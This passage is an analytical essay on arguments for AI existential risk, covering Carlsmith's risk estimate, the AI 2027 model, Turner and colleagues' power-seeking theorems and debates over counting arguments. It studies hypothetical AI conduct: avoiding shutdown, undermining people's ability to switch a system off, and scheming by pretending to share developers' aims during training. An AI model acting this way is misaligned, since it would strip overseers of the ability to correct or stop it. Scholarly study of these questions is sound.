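Nate Soares, a researcher who is much more pessimistic, objected to the multiplication itself. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this number is much too low. He worries partly about what Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which a person makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. In August 2015, for instance, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination,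 gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears the first few hurdles has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so the hurdles were not independent.

The same thing can happen with Carlsmith's premises. In a world where power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the job of controlling them has probably turned out to be hard, and people's efforts have probably been poor. The fifth premise is then more likely than it looks from here, and it is difficult to imagine that world fully enough to adjust the number. (The damage might also frighten governments into acting, which would push the other way.)

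Soares would rather list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The choice of list changes the answer more than it should. Suppose a cautious person gives 70% to every claim. If they are given six things that must all happen for disaster, they will put its chance at 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If they are instead given six things that must all happen for safety, they will put the chance of safety at 12%, and so the chance of disaster at 88%.

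Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and another version that asks for the chance that things go well. He also pointed out that asking only about the conclusion can hide how many things must happen for it to be true, and that his product is a lower bound, because AI systems could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding. As Soares says, the list of stages affects the result, and this applies to his own list too. His objection is a reason to try several lists and distrust any one answer, but it does not show that the true figure is higher than 5%.

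Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly in a 2024 essay that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and old craters. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an established theory of how they happen, so the estimates are judgements that nobody has a good way to check. The estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

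Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but some precautions are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, and a government that rejects those has made a judgement about the odds even if it never states a number. Their argument also applies to reassuring figures, since if nobody can justify an estimate of 5%, nobody can justify one of 0.38% either. Carlsmith's main purpose is to help people find out where they disagree, which doesn't require anyone to base policy on his overall estimate.

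### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group also published a computer model of how soon AI might match the best human programmers. Part of the model extrapolates the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

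A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected especially to a version in which growth keeps accelerating because each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

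*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 10*D*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it is today. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, take 33 months. If today's systems were a thousand times weaker, they would need twenty doublings to reach the same level, but the extra ten would add only 11 months, compared with 50 if every doubling took five months. On this curve, the forecast therefore depends little on how capable AI is now.

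There are reasons to expect some acceleration. A system that can do a month's work may need few new skills to do two months' work, and AI can help with AI research. But these reasons do not favour 10% over 3%, or imply that the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The formula goes beyond its evidence, as the damage functions do at six degrees.

The forecasters had published their code, helped titotal with the critique and released an improved model, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, defended the model as the least bad of its kind. *The practical value of flawed models* is a friendly reply to titotal by someone who had already experimented with the code and set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero. titotal worried most about people who base life decisions on such a model. They have to decide somehow, but they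 could do so without believing the date it predicts.

The graph also contained an error, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Time horizons in coding had since grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally shared, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the actual model. Across all their measurable predictions, they estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The estimate also depends on how the predictions are aggregated. When they aggregated individual predictions instead of categories, the original data gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

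### Forecasts that were too low

An exact forecast can just as easily make people too calm. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize calibre in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

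By his reckoning, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. The scenario's overall accuracy supports the forecasters' judgement, but it doesn't justify the accelerating curve, since a forecast can come close for reasons that its formula doesn't capture. The scenario's boldest predictions are also about 2027.

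"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, though the median for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

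Fast progress affects Carlsmith's estimate mainly through his first premise, that people will be able to build such systems by 2070. If we treat that premise and the next one, about incentives, as certain and leave the other four unchanged, the product rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. The remaining uncertainty is about whether people can keep such systems from seeking power, and whether they can stop the ones that do. Faster progress could make both tasks harder by leaving less time to prepare, or easier if AI also speeds up safety research. The benchmark scores and revenues that Todd compared do not measure how well people can do either task.

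## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Carlsmith estimated the danger from power-seeking AI without proving any theorems, while Turner and colleagues proved theorems about power-seeking but did not estimate how likely real AI systems are to seek power.

Turner and colleagues fix the environment of a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning its states and the ways of moving between them, and let the reward function vary. Then they ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

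### A robot with three places to end up

The robot in the corridor can still press its off switch, which is irreversible. Its other choice is now a door to the workshop, where it can stay for ever or walk on to a storeroom and stay there. It can't remain in the corridor. Suppose the three places are worth 3, 2 and 1 per step, but we don't know which is worth what. The last column shows the best choice for a patient robot, one whose discount factor γ is so close to 1 that only its final resting place matters:

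| Off | Workshop | Storeroom | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Door |

Two of the three places are behind the door, and each place is best in two of the six orderings. Going through the door is therefore best in four of the six, even though none of them includes a bonus for staying on.

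In the fifth row, the best choice depends on the robot's patience, because it has to spend a step in the workshop, earning 1, before it can earn 3 in the storeroom. The discounted average reward per step is (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × 3 = 1 + 2γ for the door and 2 for the switch, so the door is better only if γ is above ½. If γ is below ½, the switch and the door are each best in three orderings.

Turner and colleagues call these reorderings *permutations*, and all the permutations of one reward function together form its *orbit*. In their sense, a claim holds "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations satisfy it as satisfy its opposite. So "most" includes ties. It is also a count, and whether a count of goals can yield a probability is a separate question. (A full orbit moves the corridor's reward around too. That makes 24 orderings, and for a patient robot the door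 is best in 16 of them, the same share.)

### Power as average achievable value

Some philosophers define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula. Write *V*\*(*s*, γ) for the largest discounted sum of rewards that an agent can collect starting from state *s*, given a reward function *R*. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

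where the average is over some chosen collection of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

If the collection is the six orderings, a robot that is off gets the value of being off, which averages 2. A robot in the workshop can have the better of the workshop and the storeroom, which is worth 2 in two orderings and 3 in the other four, or about 2.67 on average. The workshop therefore has more POWER.

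Which state has the most POWER depends on the collection of reward functions. If every function in it rewards being off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues' theorems therefore compare states across whole orbits.

In the theorems, an action "seeks power" if it leads on average to states with more POWER than the alternative does. The agent's reason for taking the action doesn't matter. A robot that goes to the workshop because the workshop has the highest reward is seeking power by this definition, even if it never goes on to the storeroom.

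### More options, more power

Turner and colleagues compare options by recording how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. A state's options are the set of all records that start there. One set *contains a copy* of another if swapping the labels of some states turns every record in the second set into a record in the first. For example, swapping the labels "off" and "workshop" turns "stay off for ever" into "stay in the workshop for ever". So the workshop's options contain a copy of the off state's options, plus those involving the storeroom.

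Their first main result is that states with more options tend to have more power. If the options at *s* contain a copy of the options at *s*′, then for every discount factor

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥ POWER(*s*′, γ) for most collections of reward functions.

The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the options after action *a* contain a copy of the options after action *a*′, and the agent cannot get to either region except by taking that action now. Write *P*(*a*) for the probability that *a* is optimal, given what we believe about the reward function. Then

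*P*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*a*′) for most such beliefs.

If we know the reward function exactly, each probability is simply 1 or 0, as in the table.

The proof swaps the rewards of "off" and "workshop", which turns every ordering in which the switch is best into one in which the door is best. Different orderings stay different after the swap, so the switch cannot be best in more orderings than the door. The critics discussed below dispute the scope and meaning of the theorems, not this derivation.

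Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, where γ equals 1 and only resting places count. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one particular resting place if it has others to choose from. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's score. (As Lucas and Moll's growth model showed, what happens at a limit need not happen just short of it. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER itself changes smoothly as γ approaches 1,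 but leave the matching question about optimal actions to future work.)

The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three resting places, and another leads to a state from which it can reach two of those three. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of ¾, the average of the highest of three such numbers, and the second has ⅔. Yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Similarly, a big railway junction has trains to more places than a small station, but going through it is a detour for anyone who can take a direct train.

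### Agents that are not optimal

Training rarely produces an optimal policy for a difficult task. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

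Let *A* contain only the off state, and let *B* contain the workshop and the storeroom. In both orderings where the patient robot chooses *A*, we can swap the reward for being off with either the workshop's or the storeroom's, and the robot then chooses *B*. The two orderings produce four new ones, all different. In general, if *n* such swaps are available and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit

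number of settings that lead to *B* ≥ *n* × number of settings that lead to *A*

In the robot's case *n* is 2, which matches the four orderings against two.

This reasoning does not require the robot to choose well. A robot that heads for the place with the lowest reward also goes through the door in four of the six orderings, because being off is the worst place in only two. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utility of each outcome, and even for one that picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about. It does not hold for random movement, just as turning a steering wheel at random is different from picking a destination at random and driving there.

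The agent must be able to reach the outcomes in *B*. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects keys and swords while avoiding traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can redirect it to another room. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from a later room if the sword gives more reward than the key in the first. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can learn many different tasks. They also speculate that such methods will eventually produce systems that seek power in the real world.

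They also list cases where their results do not apply or give no reason for concern. A system might have goals that match human interests, in which case people may want it to protect itself. Its decisions might not be retargetable, as with a program that always takes the same action. Or changing its settings might redirect its individual actions but not the final outcomes.

### Goals that training leaves open

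Turner and colleagues note that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but the theorems count every permutation of a reward function equally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines what happens after training has ruled out many goals.

Krakovna and Kramar begin with CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the far end of each level. The agent's behaviour in training fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training the *training-compatible goal set*. Training gives no information about the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so shuffling those rewards produces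 another reward function in the set. The swapping argument therefore applies to the rewards of unvisited states.

The agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or go on to other states, *n* of which it could visit again and again. If the discount factor is high enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals make it avoid shutdown. This minimum is two-thirds with two such states and 99% with 99.

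Krakovna and Kramar set out the assumptions this requires. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked that goal at random from those compatible with the training. Rewards cannot be negative, and there must be finitely many states. The agent must also be unable to get from the new situation to any state it saw in training, which excludes an agent that meets something new but could return to familiar states.

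They also give the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' off state keeps giving it. If the robot's off state gave its reward of 3, 2 or 1 only once, a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would go through the door in all six orderings. Even when being off has the highest reward, a single reward of 3 is worth less than an endless series of 2s. The one-off reward therefore makes shutdown less attractive even before we count how many goals favor it.

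### Power over people

In the theorems, power is the ability to score well under many reward functions, but in the debate about AI risk the word usually means control over people and resources. An agent can have either kind of power without the other. For example, a doctor who learns a second language gains power in the technical sense without taking anything from anyone, and a robot alone on an empty planet could have a great deal of that kind of power.

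In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that arguments for AI risk tend to conflate. *Goal realisation* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals achieve them. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential risk needs the third claim.

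Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people who would rob a bank still have no interest in ruling the world.

The theorems partly support the step from the first claim to the second. A reward function in an MDP covers everything the agent values, including any scruples about robbing banks, so an optimal action is best for the agent after weighing all its values. Turner and colleagues therefore have a result about what agents would pursue, if the agents are optimal and "many" means a count of reward functions. They have no result about the scale of the pursuit. Thorstad says that power in their sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

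Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap, writing that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking, as they define it, disempowers others. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but have not proved it. Thorstad replies that an agent trying to keep its options open may not do better by getting rid of people. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he notes that having fewer others to deal with could leave an agent with fewer options.

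He also argues that avoiding shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument, because it would explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why the system would try. This is only partly right, because a system that expects people to switch it off has a reason to weaken their ability to do so, even if it has no prior wish to rule them. How far it would go depends on what it could gain or lose by trying. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which partly defends instrumental convergence, argues that the idea is more likely to predict an agent's behaviour if the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That is plausible, since the drawbacks of seeking power can more easily outweigh a small gain than an enormous one. But a theorem about permuted rewards cannot show whether an AI system will ever have such a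 chance.

### Which environments do the theorems cover?

A critic writing as Ofer argued with Turner online about the scope of the theorems. In one of his counterexamples, a car travels along a one-way street with five places to stop, the last of which is equivalent to shutdown. At each of the others, the driver can stay forever or drive on. If we shuffle the five rewards, the best place is beyond the first in four-fifths of the orderings. A patient driver therefore usually drives on from the first place, although this gives up an option and reduces the driver's power.

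Turner replied that his result about optimal actions does not cover this choice, because a driver who waits can still drive on later, so the two actions lead to overlapping sets of places. His result about where agents end up does hold, since the last place is best in only a fifth of the orderings. The theorem about actions needs something more like a fork in the road, where each branch leads to places that the other does not. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this, and a later revision does. Ofer added that the theorems do not cover states in which the agent can take an action and later undo it, which would exclude a great many ordinary decisions.

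Ofer also objected that the theorems rarely cover environments with randomness. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost always leads to one particular final screen. If even one ghost moves at random, a player who survives cannot guarantee any particular final screen, because each screen includes the ghosts' positions. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the options after surviving no longer contain an exact copy of the option of dying.

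Turner answered that environments with almost the required symmetry should almost obey the theorems. He is right in a version of the robot example where the robot, once through the door, spends 1% of its time in the wrong room by accident. The symmetry condition then fails, because no relabelling turns "off all the time" into "in the workshop 99% of the time". But the door is still best in the same four orderings of the rewards 3, 2 and 1. It would be surprising if a little randomness removed the advantage of staying on. Still, Turner only sketched an argument for the general case, and Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

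They also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. An early version of the paper suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. Ofer pointed out that swapping the labels "intact" and "broken" turns any reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase. Turner then said he had meant that most agents would not break the vase *immediately*, because an agent with an intact vase can always break it later. Ofer did not accept this version either, but the revised paper includes "immediately", an example of how much one adverb can matter in translating a theorem into prose.

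The results also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the robot's switch led to three different off states, and the robot could choose between them. With five places and five different rewards, the best place would be behind the door in only two-fifths of the orderings. Thorstad develops this point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

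Thorstad concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have a simple way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognize that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, then the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do, and the same is true of the states it could reach by avoiding shutdown. Real shutdown differs from Dreamland, because a machine that is off cannot choose between ways of being off. But the second half of the dilemma is still a serious objection, because shuffling rewards treats states as interchangeable, while an agent that understands the world may give similar rewards to similar states.

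Ofer's broadest complaint was that few readers could check any of this. He counted about 19 definitions that a reader must understand before reaching the main claim, and he could find no simple description of the environments the claim covers. He advised against citing the paper as a formal proof of a central argument for AI risk. Turner agreed with that advice but thought the paper's own cautions had made it unnecessary. He accepted that the conditions needed a clearer explanation, and said the theory had already helped him reason about new environments.

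Turner and colleagues state in their conclusion that they have not mathematically proved that superintelligent agents would seek power, a caution that Romer's critics thought authors had no duty to give. But the title, "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", is accurate only for readers who know the technical meanings of "tend", "seek" and "power" from reading the paper's 19 definitions.

### Ngo's objection and Turner's change of mind

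Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. He pointed out that a human who was optimal for reproduction would be born already knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help us predict what people do. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, because it lists the right action for every state without any of the skill a real agent needs to work it out. We also don't need to know the optimal policy to predict what a real system will do. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he could safely say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

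Turner defended studying optimal policies as a first approximation, where one solves the easy case and then asks which differences from reality matter. He also offered a more direct argument. People can see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, so an agent smarter than people should be able to see it too.

Ngo replied that a simple model can reduce its users' understanding if it describes a different phenomenon from the one they care about. He also doubted that the goals an AI system learns resemble the reward functions people might train it on. For example, neural networks might easily learn rules about how to act but have great difficulty learning to plan for distant consequences. Systems trained on almost any reward could then do well without developing goals such as survival.

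Ngo was still not optimistic about AI. His paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that AI systems with broad, misaligned goals would tend to seek power, and that training would reinforce such goals. This argument is about the goals training produces and does not depend on how an optimal policy behaves.

Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetability helps settle part of the dispute by relaxing the model's assumption of optimality. The count of four to two holds even when the robot heads for its lowest reward, so optimality was not essential. It no longer holds if the robot always presses the switch regardless of the reward function. The count requires an agent that can reach many outcomes and whose choice among them follows a goal that could have been different. Ngo's doubt about which goals neural networks learn applies to this assumption as well.

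Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies, that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that not listening had been "a serious error" which made his work much less useful. He has also said that the original paper strongly encourages a second mistake, assuming that a trained system aims at the reward its developers specify. Turner and colleagues' 2021 abstract described agents seeking power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". The revised version has "in pursuit of their objectives", which no longer assumes that developers determine what the agent pursues.

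Turner still likes the original paper and thinks it was well written within its scope, though he now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI safety. He still considers the theorems informative about systems that plan using their own model of the world and choose between plans by how much each would produce of something they care about, such as diamonds or paperclips. He thinks the paper on retargetability, unlike the original, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and the ways people train them.

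## Does a result about most goals tell us which goals a trained AI will have?

For the robot in the corridor, the door is the best choice in four of the six orderings of its rewards. This gives a trained robot a two-thirds chance of staying on only if training is equally likely to produce each ordering, and the theorems assume nothing about how training works. Getting from the theorems to that chance requires a *counting argument*, which infers the chance that an actual system's goal has some property from the share of possible goals that have it.

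### The count depends on the list

The share of goals that have some property can depend on how people list the goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is a third if we choose the line's two ends at random on the edge, a quarter if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle, and a half if we choose its distance from the centre at random. All three calculations are right, and the question has no answer until somebody says how to choose the line.

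Thorstad's Dreamland, the network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, raises the same problem for the power-seeking theorems. In his version the dream states replace the off state. The effect is easier to see if we keep the robot's three places and add ten dream states, in each of which the robot counts a different flock of sheep. Give the thirteen places thirteen different rewards and shuffle them. Each place is best in one-thirteenth of the orderings, so a patient robot prefers to dream in 10 cases out of 13. The other rows show what happens if the modeller describes the same building differently:

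| The modeller's list of places | Dreaming is best | The door is best | Off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, workshop, storeroom, ten dreams | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| The same, with the ten dreams as one state | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ten dreams, with the storeroom as 100 separate shelves | 9% | 90% | 1% |

A modeller can defend one of these lists only by arguing about what the robot might value. A modeller who lists the shelves separately assumes that the robot could value standing at shelf 12 much more than standing at shelf 13. If the robot values all the dreams alike, they should count as one. So in choosing a list, the modeller makes an assumption about the robot's goals before shuffling any rewards.

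The probabilities attached to the list also reflect the forecaster's uncertainty. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish what would help an agent achieve its goal from what an observer who doesn't know the goal would expect to help. Nearly everyone would accept an easy $10 million, but many people would avoid becoming president of the United States, because the job gets in the way of a quiet life or a career in baseball. An observer's ignorance about an agent's goals can justify a forecast, but it doesn't affect what the agent does. Levinstein and Rushing's personal estimate of the chance that advanced AI will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence is still 25%, which shows that people can doubt the count and remain worried.

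### Values somebody could easily have had

An agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added to the options, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The shuffled values would matter only if he could easily have had them, and his upbringing made that unlikely.

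In an earlier paper, Thorstad makes the same complaint about how the argument treats developers. Proving that one could shuffle a good reward function into many bad ones shows what might happen if developers used no judgement in designing the system. We want to know what will happen when they do use judgement, even if they use it badly.

To predict whether a trained AI will have a harmful goal, we have to multiply the number of harmful and harmless goals by the chance that training produces any given goal of each kind. We can work out those chances only from knowledge of training, not by counting goals. Suppose harmful goals outnumber harmless ones by a thousand to one. If training is equally likely to produce any goal, it will produce a harmful one 99.9% of the time. If it is a million times more likely to produce any given harmless goal than any given harmful one, the odds are a thousand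 to one in favour of a harmless goal.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares people who leave out the second number to creationists. Some creationists argue that evolution could never have found a working protein, because nearly all possible chains of amino acids are useless. They forget that evolution modifies proteins that already work. AI developers similarly start from human writing and existing systems rather than drawing at random from all possible minds. Gyges is right about where the search starts, but that offers less reassurance about where it ends. Gyges accepts that things could go very wrong if researchers misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand what they have.

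The argument from counting goals is stronger when training leaves a system's goal open, as it did for Krakovna and Kramar's agent, which could have been pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. Thorstad's upbringing gave him plenty of practice in dealing with other people, including old ladies, but an AI system's first real chance to escape its developers' control may resemble nothing in its training. If several goals fit the training equally well and lead to different behaviour only in that new situation, the fact that escape would serve most of them is a reason for concern.

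Thorstad doubts that training leaves the goals of modern language models so open. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, because its purpose would be to reduce suffering. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection when asked, but not what a model would do in the middle of a task.

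### Do schemers outnumber other systems?

The same issue arises in a dispute about *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for expecting this. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now will help it get the chance to pursue it. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

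Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits this version is not especially principled.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). In the parody, a neural network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. If the network gets all the examples right, the number of ways it could answer the remaining problems is 19,999 multiplied by itself nearly 100 million times. Almost all of those ways get almost all of the remaining problems wrong. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should learn the examples and fail on new problems. In practice, networks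 trained on this task can solve problems they have not seen.

Bad solutions are also fairly common and within reach of training. Tom Goldstein and his colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. In one experiment, these networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks' internal numbers usually differed only slightly from the good network's, yet ordinary training did not produce them.

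Several critics, including the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, answered that the parody counts the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. In a system with 100 bits of memory, a rule that takes 20 bits to write down leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ settings of the memory contain it. A rule that takes 70 bits leaves 30 free, so only 2³⁰ settings contain it. A setting picked at random would therefore be 2⁵⁰ times, or about a quadrillion times, as likely to contain the simpler rule. The rules of addition are much simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

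This correction makes counting a defensible method, but it does not establish Carlsmith's conclusion. Someone would still have to show that more settings produce schemers, or that training reaches those settings more easily, and nobody understands training well enough to do that. There are suggestive arguments on both sides. A schemer has to behave very differently when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed, but Belrose and Pope point out that neural networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change little. A schemer also needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. On the other side, one commenter argued that a design that takes its goal from whatever is in memory is very simple to specify, and that most of what could be there would be nothing like human values.

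The parody also leaves out a difference between adding and scheming. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers on new problems, so further training will correct it. The agent in the coin game could be corrected in the same way. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. But a schemer that knows it is in training gives the right answers on purpose, so more examples won't expose it. The success of ordinary training is therefore good evidence about systems that cannot tell when they are in training, but much weaker evidence about systems that can.

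Belrose and Pope also object that counting goals makes sense only if a system stores its goal separately from the skills it uses to pursue it. They describe a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it could choose from a huge number of plans, they expect it to pick something odd, such as cleaning the operating theatre all day and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits. If they are right, replacing the second program with one that rates something else would not make the system good at pursuing the new goal. They are therefore doubting retargetability, which Turner and Tadepalli's theorem assumes. Their doubt is more convincing for this planner, which only scores plans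 that something else has written, than for a system that can work out how to achieve its goal.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the chance of scheming arising on its own in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Its criticism of counting arguments does not support a figure that low. Someone who rejects a bad argument for scheming should return to the probability they gave scheming before they heard it, which may have been far above 0.1%. The arguments about what networks learn easily are evidence against scheming, but they are as informal as the arguments for it.

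### What follows if goals really are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what a rational agent would then tend to do. He counts even a slight tendency, so if the agent has *n* options, a probability above 1/*n* of choosing a particular one is enough.

He finds that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that leave it more choices later. To illustrate the first tendency, suppose the agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is seldom very high, so it is the best option only 7/24 of the time, or 29%. A and B are each best 35% of the time.

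Gallow does not find a general tendency to survive, gather resources or improve oneself. An agent that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build a fortune first, because that would delay the milk. The tendencies he does find can also conflict, since an option that leaves more choices for later often leaves more to chance. In an online discussion, Gallow said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision. He also asked critics of his way of spreading probability over desires what they would use instead, which is a fair question for anyone who says that "most" goals favour something.

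Even the tendency of agents to keep their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can choose means rationally without preserving its goals.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles between outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers everything the other does and more. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which has the same result as being off.

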